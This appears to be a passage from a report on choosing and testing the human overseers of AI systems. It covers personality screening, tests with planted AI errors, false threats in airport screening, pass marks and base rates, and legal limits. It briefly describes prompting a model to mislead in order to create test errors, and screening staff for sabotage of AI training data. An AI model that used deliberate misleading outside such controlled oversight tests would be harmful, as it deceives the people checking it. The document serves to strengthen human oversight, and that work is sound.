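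If the pairings hold up, they are a problem for anyone who screens on personality. Employers would most naturally look for conscientiousness, but in this experiment conscientious people wrote better text with one style of agent and worse text with another. A test validated on this year's system could stop predicting performance, or favor the wrong people, when the supplier changes the system's conversational style. The researchers expect the particular results to depend on the model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Making ads is also different from checking an AI's work, and the experiment didn't measure how many of the agent's errors people let through.

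Letting overseers choose their own AI's personality is unlikely to solve this, because the assistant they like best may be the one least likely to tell them they are wrong. In an experiment with 1,000 participants, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that people preferred assistants that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy.

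### Selection and the other remedies

The table compares the changes with a measured effect. The first three rows come from a randomized experiment. The fourth uses the refusal rates of Anthropic's professional testers, and the last is calculated from the trait's correlation with switching.

| Change | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, AI always wrong so far (Jones and colleagues) | Giving up a right answer | 48% | 21% |
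| Feedback, AI always right so far (Jones and colleagues) | Giving up a right answer | 38% | 67% |
| Bare recommendation instead of a conversation (Jones and colleagues) | Giving up a right answer | 42% | 17% |
| Meeting the request early in a session instead of after 50 others | Approving a dangerous command | 95% | 83% |
| Hiring the top half on need for cognition (Jones and colleagues) | Switching to the AI's answer | – | About 3 points lower |

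Feedback has the largest effect in both directions, so the employer has to consider what overseers learn from it. A monthly report that the AI was right 98% of the time encourages them to stop checking. Reviewing the errors with them and showing what those cases had in common would at least direct their attention to where it is needed, though the experiments didn't test this kind of feedback. In many jobs, people also find out late or never whether the AI was right, for instance when nobody follows up a rejected insurance claim.

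The testers' figures suggest limiting how many requests an overseer handles in one sitting, or rotating people between tasks. They don't show whether a break would restore the early refusal rate, and even that rate was poor. Older research on complacency also supports limiting workload, because operators neglected highly reliable automation mainly when they had other work to do. If an employer gives an overseer a second job to fill the quiet hours, the extra work may cause neglect that the employer later blames on the overseer's character.

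The effect of training is harder to quantify. Crew resource management (CRM) courses improved most pilots' attitudes but hardened those of a few, and West Point cadets judged an algorithm better than civilians did, but neither result shows how many AI errors a course would prevent. Training in the specific ways a system fails seems more promising than a general warning, since participants in the chatbot experiments switched despite a general warning.

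A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose half of a firm's overseers check carefully and miss 20% of the AI's errors, while the other half rarely check and miss 90%. That is roughly the kind of split between people who always and never checked a chatbot's answers. Working alone, they would miss 55% of the errors on average. If two randomly chosen overseers reviewed every output, and their mistakes were unrelated, 30% of errors would get past both. Always pairing a careful overseer with a careless one would reduce that to 18%.

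Those numbers are optimistic, because an error that fools one reviewer would often fool anybody, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved something may look less closely. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would reduce the latter problem. Using two reviewers also doubles the labour, so it makes most sense for outputs that could do serious harm.

In the same example, if the firm could identify the careful half and hired only them, one reviewer per output would miss 20% of the errors, nearly as good as the mixed pairs at half the cost. No personality questionnaire comes close to identifying them. To do that, a firm would have to watch people check an AI's work on more than one occasion.

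A firm could use even a rough measure of who checks the AI's work to decide whom to pair, whose work to sample more often and who should handle the riskiest outputs, without rejecting anyone. Selection can also help where other remedies don't work. Feedback about the AI's errors won't stop someone who wants to sabotage it. And when errors come to light only years later, as they might with a missed tumour or a badly designed bridge, feedback comes too slowly to teach overseers caution, so the employer has more reason to start with people who have already shown it.

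## Testing candidates with planted AI errors

An employer can ask candidates how carefully they would check an AI's work, or give them AI work containing known mistakes and see which ones they miss. The second method costs more because someone has to collect realistic tasks and plant the mistakes. Research on hiring in general gives some idea of whether it is worth the extra cost.

### Questionnaires, interviews and work samples

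For over 20 years, the standard guide to hiring methods was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated its estimates of how well each method predicts job performance and found that many were too high. Earlier researchers had raised their estimates because people who get hired vary less than people who apply. This correction makes sense if employers used the test to choose those people. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom employers had almost always hired by other means, so the correction was usually far too large.

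| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Validity is lower than this in a tenth of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

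All these figures are corrected for inconsistent performance ratings, so an employer would see somewhat lower correlations. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, reported an even lower correlation for mental ability tests, 0.23, across 113 studies from this century.

The best methods are specific to the job. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on the same scale. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. General questionnaires do worse, although asking about conscientiousness at work, rather than in life as a whole, raises the validity from 0.21 to 0.25.

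Structured interviews predict overall job performance better than work samples do, but they may not be better for choosing overseers. Overall performance can include being a helpful colleague, while an employer choosing overseers needs to predict only how many of the AI's errors they will let through. A candidate may describe very well how she once overruled a computer and still miss the next mistake. Employers can also use both methods. If interview and work-sample scores correlated at 0.3, for example, using both would give a validity of about 0.47.

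### Faking

Applicants can exaggerate their virtues on a questionnaire, and those who do are more likely to get the job. If a fifth of applicants inflated their scores by one standard deviation and the employer hired the top tenth, fakers would make up more than half of those hired.

Forced-choice questionnaires, such as the Army's TAPAS, stop applicants from claiming every virtue, but the paired statements may not sound equally useful for a particular job. Anyone applying to oversee an AI would know to pick "I double-check other people's work" over "I make friends easily". The designers would have to pair statements that seem equally desirable for that job.

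Forced choice also makes scoring harder. A candidate who picks diligence over friendliness shows that she is more diligent than friendly, but not that she is more diligent than other candidates. Under simple scoring, everyone's points add up to the same total, so someone strong in every trait can get the same scores as someone weak in all of them. Statistical models can reduce this problem by estimating each trait from many pairs, but they need a lot of data to set up.

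A good result on a test with planted errors is much harder to fake, because candidates can't pretend to have found a mistake. However, they can still try harder than they would on the job.

### Building the test

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in AI advice to find people who rely on it too much. They describe a procedure for existing staff and did not test it in an experiment. A hiring test could work like this:

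1. Take real tasks from the job, and show the AI's answer when an overseer would normally see it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the AI's advice. That order can reduce overtrust, so it would flatter candidates for a job in which the AI's answer appears first. Keep the job's time pressure too.
2. Plant errors, and have experts grade how much harm each would do. Mistakes that the AI has really made are best. Hunter and colleagues also show how to manufacture them by instructing a model to mislead, which made GPT-4o Mini give a wrong diagnosis for a heart sound. But a model trying to deceive may be more persuasive than one that errs by accident.
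3. Include plenty of correct outputs, some of them surprising, so that candidates can't do well by refusing everything.
4. Give candidates a few similar tasks without the AI. Someone who can't solve these either may need training in the subject more than a warning about overtrust.
5. Record what candidates open, how long they take and what they change, as well as their verdicts. Approving a sound output after two seconds looks the same in the verdicts as approving it after a proper check. If the AI's output is text, record whether candidates copy, edit or correct it, a measure listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).
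6. Score overtrust as the share of planted errors accepted, and rejection as the share of correct outputs refused. Keep the two scores separate, because a single accuracy figure can favour the wrong person, as it did with overseers A and B.
7. Retest the candidates some weeks later with new tasks.

The retest shows whether a candidate's score reflects a habit or just that day's mood. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found in two experiments that people's overtrust in the first half of a session predicted their overtrust in the second half (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2023). But both halves took place on the same day, so the result doesn't show that the tendency lasts.

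### Two planted errors

A later experiment tested how few planted errors are enough to identify people who overtrust an AI. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) asked 147 online volunteers to spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines for imaginary aliens. Choosing each alien's medicine meant solving a logic puzzle, and an AI often recommended an answer. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe question, for which the researchers deliberately made the AI's recommendation wrong.

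The researchers used "overreliers" to mean the half of the volunteers who most often followed poor recommendations. Two probe questions, which took about six minutes to reach, were enough to put 92% of people in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding personality scores and response times did not improve the prediction. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones, probably because most people rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard.

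The 92% figure probably overstates how well two probes would predict later behaviour. The researchers classified people by what they did in the same ten minutes, including how they answered the probes. By a rough count, about half the poor recommendations people saw in that time were probes, so the prediction was partly circular.

In a second experiment with 526 people, Swaroop and colleagues used two probes to classify each person and then adapted the AI's help. They hid recommendations that the AI was uncertain about from overreliers. These overreliers were then 3 points more accurate than the AI, while overreliers who always saw the AI's answer first were 3 points less accurate than it. The other participants gained nothing from adapted help and took longer on each puzzle. Across all participants, adapted help was no more accurate than always showing the AI's answer first.

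Even the 6-point gain for overreliers depended on the researchers making the AI uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. Hiding its uncertain answers therefore kept overreliers from seeing any wrong ones. Few employers will have such an AI. A real AI is sometimes confidently wrong, and hiding its uncertain answers would not remove those errors.

### False threats at airports

Airports already plant errors in live work. Their software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the security officer learns afterwards that the threat was false. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who find too few of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

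In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that officers at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats. These scores seem useful for comparing officers, since those who find more fake threats also do better on a certification test. But Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well officers detect real threats. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic. In some, the weapon appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay in plain view, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it.

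Planted AI errors can look artificial too, for example when a human-written sentence doesn't match the AI's usual style. They can also do more damage than a false bomb, which disappears from the screen. A false diagnosis could reach a patient, so an employer who plants errors in live work must be able to withdraw them in time. Hunter and colleagues would avoid planting errors during medical emergencies, and would test people who work on nuclear command only in a separate training environment.

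### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to lapses of attention.

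A test in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore overstate how many errors candidates would catch on the job. If rarity affects AI oversight as much as it affected Wolfe's searchers, someone who missed 7% of the errors in such a test would miss 30% in a job where the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The effect may be larger or smaller when people check code or legal documents, since participants in these experiments searched images. The candidates' ranking could also change, because the person who is best at finding frequent errors may not be the one who stays alert when errors are rare.

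Planting errors in live work makes errors more common, so it changes the behaviour that the employer is trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that each contained a T raised the overall share to 25%, and the students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

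This is good for safety, but it may only help with the kinds of error that the employer plants. When the students had two different targets to find, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. An overseer who regularly sees planted arithmetic mistakes might get better at catching those but not at noticing an invented citation.

### How many errors a test needs

A candidate who accepts 8 of 20 planted errors has an overtrust score of 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so her true rate could easily be as low as 20% or as high as 60%. With 100 planted errors, the standard error falls to about 5 points and the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. Comparing two candidates takes even more data. With 20 errors each, their scores must differ by about 30 points before luck is an unlikely explanation.

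A test with 20 errors can still be good enough to rank candidates who differ widely. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, scores on two such tests would correlate at about 0.8. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, the correlation drops to about 0.5, and much of the ranking is luck.

A test is hard to make both precise and realistic. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a candidate would have to review 10,000 outputs to meet 100 errors, which would take more than 300 hours at two minutes each. A workable compromise is a hiring test with 20 errors among 100 outputs, which takes a little over three hours, followed by occasional planted errors during several months of real work. The hiring test would roughly rank the candidates, and the later errors would show how they perform when mistakes are rare.

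### Performance on an ordinary day

Sackett and colleagues distinguish between maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, and typical performance, what they do over a long period. In US Army research in the 1980s, trained observers recorded each step as soldiers did tasks such as fixing a broken radio. Most soldiers probably did their best for that short time, so the results showed their skill better than their everyday effort.

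An overseer's everyday effort matters at least as much as her skill. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often as a session went on, so a short test would have made them look better than they were. A longer test with some errors near the end would be more realistic. The employer could also ask candidates to work at a normal pace instead of telling them to look for errors. Candidates might still try harder than they would on the job, because they would know they were being assessed and would want to be hired.

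Planted errors during a trial period come closer to measuring typical performance, especially if the overseer doesn't know when to expect them, but a single week's results can still be misleading. Sackett and colleagues cite a study of supermarket cashiers that found an average correlation of 0.80 between their speeds in different weeks. Performance at checking an AI's work may well vary more from week to week than cashiers' speed does.

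### When the AI model changes

A test based on one AI model measures how well people catch that model's mistakes. When the supplier replaces the model, the test may include errors the new one doesn't make and leave out errors it does. The replacement may also change how overseers behave. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which people's performance changed after an update altered the AI's errors or explanations. In their own experiments, the more careful participants seemed to form habits based on the kind of help they received early on, and to keep them when the help changed.

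After a major update, the employer should therefore collect the new model's errors and use them to replace the outdated ones in the test. The employer can check whether old and new scores are comparable by giving some people both versions. Current overseers should also take the new test, because people who caught the old model's errors may miss the new model's.

### Checking that the test works

An employer needs evidence that people who do badly on the test also let more errors through at work. The 20-minute alien experiments can't provide it. The best design is to test all applicants, put the scores aside and hire by the usual methods. Over the next six months, the employer would plant occasional errors in the AI outputs the new overseers review, and count how many errors they accept and how many correct outputs they reject. The people running this part should not know the test scores.

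The employer should not use the scores for hiring during the study. If it hired only the top-scoring half of candidates, there would be no low scorers to compare them with, and a true validity of 0.3 would look like about 0.19.

Testing current overseers is quicker, but they have less reason than applicants to try especially hard, and some of the worst may already have left. Sackett and colleagues suggest also giving the test to applicants without using their scores in hiring. The employer can then see how much more applicants vary than employees and adjust the estimate.

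The study also needs enough overseers to give the employer a good chance of detecting a real effect. For an 80% chance, it needs about 85 overseers if the test's validity is 0.3, about 194 if it is 0.2, and nearly 800 if it is 0.1. Even with 85 people, a result of 0.3 would be consistent with a true validity anywhere from 0.09 to 0.48. A firm with six overseers can't do this alone, but several firms that use the same AI could pool their results. Someone other than the test's seller should analyse the data, since publishers of integrity tests reported much higher validities than independent researchers did.

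The researchers should fix the scoring rules before they see the results, or confirm them on a new group of people. Otherwise, they may choose rules that happen to suit the first group and fail with the next. They should also give everyone a structured interview and a job knowledge test. If either predicts missed errors as well as the planted-error test does, the employer can save the cost of planting errors in a hiring test.

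## Setting a pass mark and counting the wrong decisions

With any pass mark on a test, the employer turns away some people who would have done the job well (false positives) and hires some who go on to fail (misses). The number of each kind of error depends on the test's validity, the pass mark and the base rate.

### A common failure

Suppose an employer has 1,000 candidates and defines overtrust as being among the 200 who would accept the most AI errors. The employer needs a cutoff because every overseer accepts some errors. The candidates take a test with a validity of 0.3, close to the average for work samples, and the employer rejects the 200 with the worst scores.

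Psychologists have used the same method for such problems since Taylor and Russell published tables for it in 1939. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a statistics package, gives the formula. In this case it works as follows, counting a high test score as a bad result:

1. Assume that test scores and the tendency to overtrust both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is the validity, 0.3.
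2. Find the cut-offs. The top fifth of a bell curve starts 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the cut-off is 0.84 on both scales.
3. Find the share of people who are above both cut-offs. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 6.6%, or 66 people in 1,000.
4. Subtract. The employer turns away 200 people, so 200 − 66 = 134 of them would not have overtrusted. There were also 200 overtrusters, so 134 of them get through.

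A spreadsheet can do the third step by brute force. For each of 100,000 imaginary candidates, draw two random numbers, x and e, from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let x be the test score and 0.3x + 0.954e the tendency to overtrust (0.954 is the square root of 1 − 0.3²), then count the candidates who exceed 0.84 on both. Changing the 0.3 gives the results for other validities:

| Validity | Turned away, would have overtrusted | Turned away, would not have | Overtrusters among the 800 accepted |
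|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (names drawn at random) | 40 | 160 | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 48 | 152 | 19.0% |
| 0.3 | 66 | 134 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 87 | 113 | 14.1% |

With a validity of 0.3, two thirds of the people turned away would not have overtrusted the AI, and the overtrust rate among those accepted falls by only about 3 percentage points. The test catches 66 overtrusters among the 200 people turned away, compared with 40 if those 200 were chosen at random. With a validity of 0.1, roughly what personality tests achieved in flying schools, it catches eight more than random selection. Even with a validity of 0.5, which is higher than the average for any hiring method in the table by Sackett and colleagues, most of the people turned away would not have overtrusted the AI.

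The test would make little difference to a small firm. If the firm hired six overseers from the 800 accepted candidates, it would have a 33% chance of getting no overtrusters, compared with 26% without the test.

These figures depend on the bell curves, which the guide calls a modelling assumption. In the experiment on checking a chatbot's answers, most people checked either everything or nothing, a pattern far from a bell curve. An employer who has real scores and error counts should use those instead.

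A test's measured validity is also lower when researchers record only whether each overseer failed, instead of using a finer measure. In an example from Carretta and Ree's *Pilot Selection Methods* (2000), a US Air Force report, a correlation of 0.50 drops to 0.35 when the outcome is pass or fail and 80% pass. By the same arithmetic, a validity of 0.3 against a yes-or-no outcome corresponds to about 0.43 on the underlying scale, and the test would catch about 79 overtrusters instead of 66.

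### A rare failure

Now suppose that 10 of 10,000 staff would commit sabotage, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The test flags 8 saboteurs and misses 2. It also flags 999 innocent people, so less than 1% of the 1,007 people flagged are saboteurs.

This imaginary sabotage test is better than anything an employer could buy. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did a similar calculation for lie detectors, which several federal agencies use to screen staff. It assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees and an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council considered 0.90 higher than real polygraph screening achieves. The sabotage test would score about 0.93.

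| Polygraph pass mark | People who fail | Spies among them | Loyal employees among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The lenient mark classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. A vendor's claim about overall accuracy is therefore worthless when the failure is rare, and a buyer should ask for the four numbers in each row.

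Failing the same polygraph would be much stronger evidence of guilt in a group with more guilty people. The National Research Council calculates that if half of 10,000 criminal suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the pass mark. Among the employees, only 0.5% to 5% of those who failed would be guilty. The difference comes from the base rate, which mattered more than the test's accuracy or the pass mark over the range the Council examined.

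Testing fewer people leaves a more manageable number to investigate, but a flagged person is no more likely to be guilty if sabotage is as rare in the tested group as among other staff. For example, if the firm tests only the 500 engineers who can alter the AI's training data, the test will flag about 50 of them.

Passing the test also lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly. With the lenient mark, it falls from 10 in 10,000 before the test to 8 in 10,000 after a pass. Yet the Council found a widespread belief among officials that a person who passes is "cleared". It thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed several such tests before doing considerable damage. If an employer lets an engineer change a model without a second person's approval because she passed a screening test, the employer may be less safe than with no test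 at all.

The Council did think that polygraph screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe it works. These benefits depend little on whether the test can tell spies from other people, and the Council found hardly any research on how large they are.

### Choosing the mark from the costs

The best pass mark depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the chance that a candidate with a given score would overtrust, M the loss from hiring an overtruster and F the loss from turning away somebody good. Hiring the candidate has an expected loss of p × M, and turning her away has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. The employer should turn her away when p is greater than F / (F + M).

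For the test with a validity of 0.3 and a base rate of 20%, the rule gives very different pass marks:

| Cost of hiring an overtruster, compared with losing a good candidate | Turn away if the chance of overtrust is above | Turned away, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2 or 3 |
| 3 times as high | 25% | About 250 |
| 10 times as high | 9% | About 925 |

If hiring an overtruster is only as bad as rejecting a good candidate, the employer should hardly use the test, because almost no score is bad enough to make overtrust more likely than not. Rejecting the 200 candidates with the worst scores, as in the first example, makes sense if hiring an overtruster is about 2.7 times as bad as losing a good candidate. If it is ten times as bad, only the best 75 candidates should pass, and an employer with 100 posts to fill would need other safeguards for the remaining 25 hires.

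F varies a lot between jobs. The National Research Council notes that turning away a nuclear physicist probably does more harm to both sides than turning away a baggage screener, because the employer will find it harder to fill the job and the applicant will find it harder to get a similar one. A false positive also does less harm to an applicant and employer than to a trained employee and employer. An employer could therefore use a stricter mark for hiring than for removing current overseers.

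M depends on what the overseer can let through. A hospital can estimate it from the number of scans the overseer reads, how often the AI is wrong and what a missed bleed leads to. The harm from sabotage is harder to estimate. By the same rule, dismissing everyone the sabotage test flagged would be worthwhile only if a saboteur did more than about 125 times as much harm as losing a good employee. That may be true of someone who handles nuclear weapons, but it is very unlikely in a claims office. Even where it is true, investigating the 1,007 people flagged would usually cost less than dismissing them.

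The Council advised against reducing the polygraph decision to a calculation like this. It thought the figures too uncertain, and saw no scientific way to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That is a good reason not to trust a precise answer, but a rough calculation is still useful, because an employer who sets a pass mark without one implicitly decides how bad one kind of wrong decision is compared with the other.

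### Overtrust and rejection need different marks

Overtrust and rejection seldom do equal harm. Suppose a hospital judges that an overseer who misses the AI's errors does three times as much harm as losing a good candidate, and that one who needlessly refuses sound advice does about as much. If the tests for both traits are equally valid and the traits are equally common, the hospital should turn away about a quarter of candidates for overtrust and almost none for rejection. A firm that uses AI to sort routine mail might reasonably do the reverse, because a misplaced letter matters little and an overseer who rechecks everything wastes the money the system was meant to save.

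A single score for general trust in machines cannot screen out both overtrust and rejection. Suppose trust correlates at 0.3 with overtrust and at −0.3 with rejection, and 20% of candidates would commit each failure. If the employer turns away the 200 most trusting people, the overtrust rate among the rest falls from 20% to 16.7%, but the rejection rate rises to 22.6%.

If the employer turns away the 100 most trusting and the 100 least trusting candidates, both rates fall only to 19.4%. Four fifths of the candidates remain, and many of the people who fail in either way have ordinary trust scores.

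A planted-error test avoids some of this because it gives two separate scores, and the employer can set a pass mark for each. Using two marks requires more applicants, though. If the scores are unrelated and the employer wants above-average results on both, a quarter of candidates qualify. If people who accept fewer errors also tend to refuse more good outputs, so that the scores correlate at −0.5, only a sixth qualify. Those who qualify are more likely to be good at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

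### Range restriction

All these calculations depend on a figure for validity. The figure an employer sees may be too low because earlier selection has narrowed the spread of scores (range restriction), as it did for IQ among the Air Force trainees.

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. Carretta and Ree report that the combined score had a correlation of 0.64 with the outcome of training. Only 136 of the men would have qualified under the strict standards then in force, and among them the correlation was 0.18. For one test of physical coordination, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.03, so researchers who had studied only the qualified men might well have discarded a useful test.

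Few employers will hire people who failed the test just to see what happens, so researchers usually estimate the full correlation with a formula:

corrected validity = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the observed correlation, and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. The formula assumes that the relationship between test scores and performance follows the same straight line across the whole range, including among low scorers whom nobody hired. It also requires a value for U, which is often a guess.

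The corrected validity can depend heavily on the guess for U. Suppose a firm tests its current overseers and finds a correlation of 0.19 with errors caught. If it had hired the top half of applicants on this same test, U would be about 1.67 and the corrected validity 0.31. If it had hired them by interview, the corrected validity would probably be at most about 0.21. Sackett and colleagues calculate that selection by another method usually raises U by less than 10%, because different methods are only loosely related. In the first example of this section, a test with a validity of 0.31 would catch 67 of the 200 overtrusters, and one with 0.21 would catch 58.

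When there is no sound basis for estimating U, Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that this also assumes a value for U, exactly 1. They cite averages that correspond to a U of about 1.1 for personality traits and 1.4 for mental ability tests. They suggest estimating the spread among applicants from national data, adjusted downwards because people who apply for the same job resemble each other. They also note that the usual formulas don't directly fit hiring in several stages, where applicants must pass one test before they take the next.

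Sackett and colleagues' advice seems the safer of the two for a new test of AI overseers, because nobody chose the current overseers with that test. A buyer should ask for both the uncorrected and corrected figures, and for the value of U used in the correction.

One argument against correcting at all, which Carretta and Ree cite from Damos (1996), is that organisations never give selection tests to a completely unscreened population. Carretta and Ree disagree, citing the wartime experiment as evidence. Both sides have a point, because the right comparison depends on who will take the test. An employer who plans to test only people who have already passed an interview needs the validity among those people, while one who will give the test first, in place of the interview, needs an estimate for all applicants.

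### Where screening pays

Screening is most worthwhile when many people apply for each post, bad hires are costly, the first test is cheap and a better check follows it. The wartime air forces met all of these conditions. According to the Aviation Psychology Program's *Stanines*, a summary of the army's research, well over a million young men took a paper test that one examiner could give to a large group. About 650,000 passed. A longer set of tests, some of which needed special apparatus, then produced a score from 1 to 9 for each type of aircrew training.

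About 4 in 100 men with a pilot score of 9 failed the first stage of pilot training, compared with 77 in 100 of those with a score of 1. The tests measured things like coordination, mechanical understanding and knowledge of aviation, and the score included credit for flying experience. The results therefore show what screening can achieve when the tests closely match the work, but not what a personality questionnaire can achieve. The army also found that higher standards reduced the cost of training but required more candidates.

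An employer of AI overseers could copy the two stages on a smaller scale. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 posts, and 200 of them would overtrust. All the applicants take a short online test with a validity of 0.3, and the 200 who score best take a three-hour test with planted errors. Assume the second test has a validity of 0.4, which is optimistic but possible, and that the two tests are related only because both measure overtrust. The employer hires the 50 who do best on the second test.

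| Method of choosing 50 people from 1,000 | Long tests given | Overtrusters among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 10 |
| Short test only | 0 | 3.2 |
| Long test only | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| Short test, then long test for the best 200 | 200 | 1.4 |

The two-stage method does slightly better than giving everyone the long test, because it uses both tests, and it needs only a fifth as many long tests. If the short test costs $10 per person and the long one $200, two-stage testing costs $50,000 and keeps out between eight and nine overtrusters. It pays for itself if each of them would have cost the firm more than about $6,000. For comparison, Carretta and Ree cite estimates from the 1980s that each failed trainee cost the US Air Force between $50,000 and $80,000.

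The employer in this example still turns away hundreds of people who would have been good overseers. It can do so and still fill its posts, because it has only 50 and must reject 950 applicants anyway. Without so many extra applicants, most of the benefit disappears. If only 60 people applied for the 50 posts, giving all of them the long test and rejecting the ten with the worst results would leave about eight overtrusters among those hired, compared with ten if the employer had chosen at random.

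A second stage helps less with sabotage. Doctors can follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, which is much more accurate, but the National Research Council knew of no comparable test to follow a polygraph. It concluded that agencies that use polygraphs at all should treat a failed one only as a reason to investigate further. Suppose a firm investigates the 1,007 people whom the sabotage test flagged, and the investigation clears 95% of the innocent and identifies 80% of the saboteurs. About 56 people would remain under suspicion, about 50 of them innocent.

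## Legal limits and side effects of screening

Laws on disability, discrimination and data protection restrict what an employer may ask candidates and what it may do with the answers. Screening also encourages people to hide problems, because they could lose a job over a bad result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require employers to screen overseers for personality. Two of its articles deal with the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, and neither mentions personality or psychological tests.

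The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a modest goal, since a general warning did little to protect people in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues.

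Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The competence requirement is the closest either article comes to a rule about selection. A planted-error test would provide reasonable evidence of competence, but a Big Five questionnaire would provide very little.

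Article 14 has one stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Even this rule doesn't require those people to have any particular traits beyond competence.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the August 2026 start date of the rules for many high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that flags bleeds on scans would normally count as a medical device.

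### Medical and personality tests in the United States

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not give applicants a medical examination until it has made them a conditional job offer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, counts some psychological tests as medical. Its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) treats a test as medical if it provides evidence that would help identify a mental disorder, but not if an employer designs and uses it only to measure things like honesty or habits.

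According to an informal EEOC staff letter (2003), tests for poor judgement, poor impulse control and a quick temper are not medical. By the same reasoning, employers could probably ask applicants about complacency or need for cognition. Asking about neuroticism is riskier, because questions about worry and low mood resemble those a clinician would ask.

The best-known case concerned the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire that some researchers have defended for use in nuclear plants. Rent-A-Center, which rents out furniture and appliances, gave nine tests to employees who wanted a promotion. The tests included 502 MMPI questions, among them the true-or-false statement "My soul sometimes leaves my body." The company would not promote anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests. Three brothers who exceeded that limit sued on behalf of employees at 106 Illinois stores.

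In *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center*, a federal appeals court treated the MMPI as a medical examination and found that Rent-A-Center had broken the law. The company argued that it had used the test only to measure personality and that no psychologist had interpreted the results. Judge Evans (2005), writing for the court, rejected this defence because someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and could lose a promotion as a result, whatever the company's purpose. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the lower court then ordered Rent-A-Center to remove the test results from its premises and stop considering them.

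The ruling doesn't ban clinical tests at every stage of hiring. Both sides had agreed to treat these tests as given before a job offer, and Rent-A-Center chose not to argue that the MMPI was job-related and necessary. Other courts may disagree with the ruling, as MTTLR, a Michigan law journal, described a split between this court and another federal appeals court over tests based on the MMPI.

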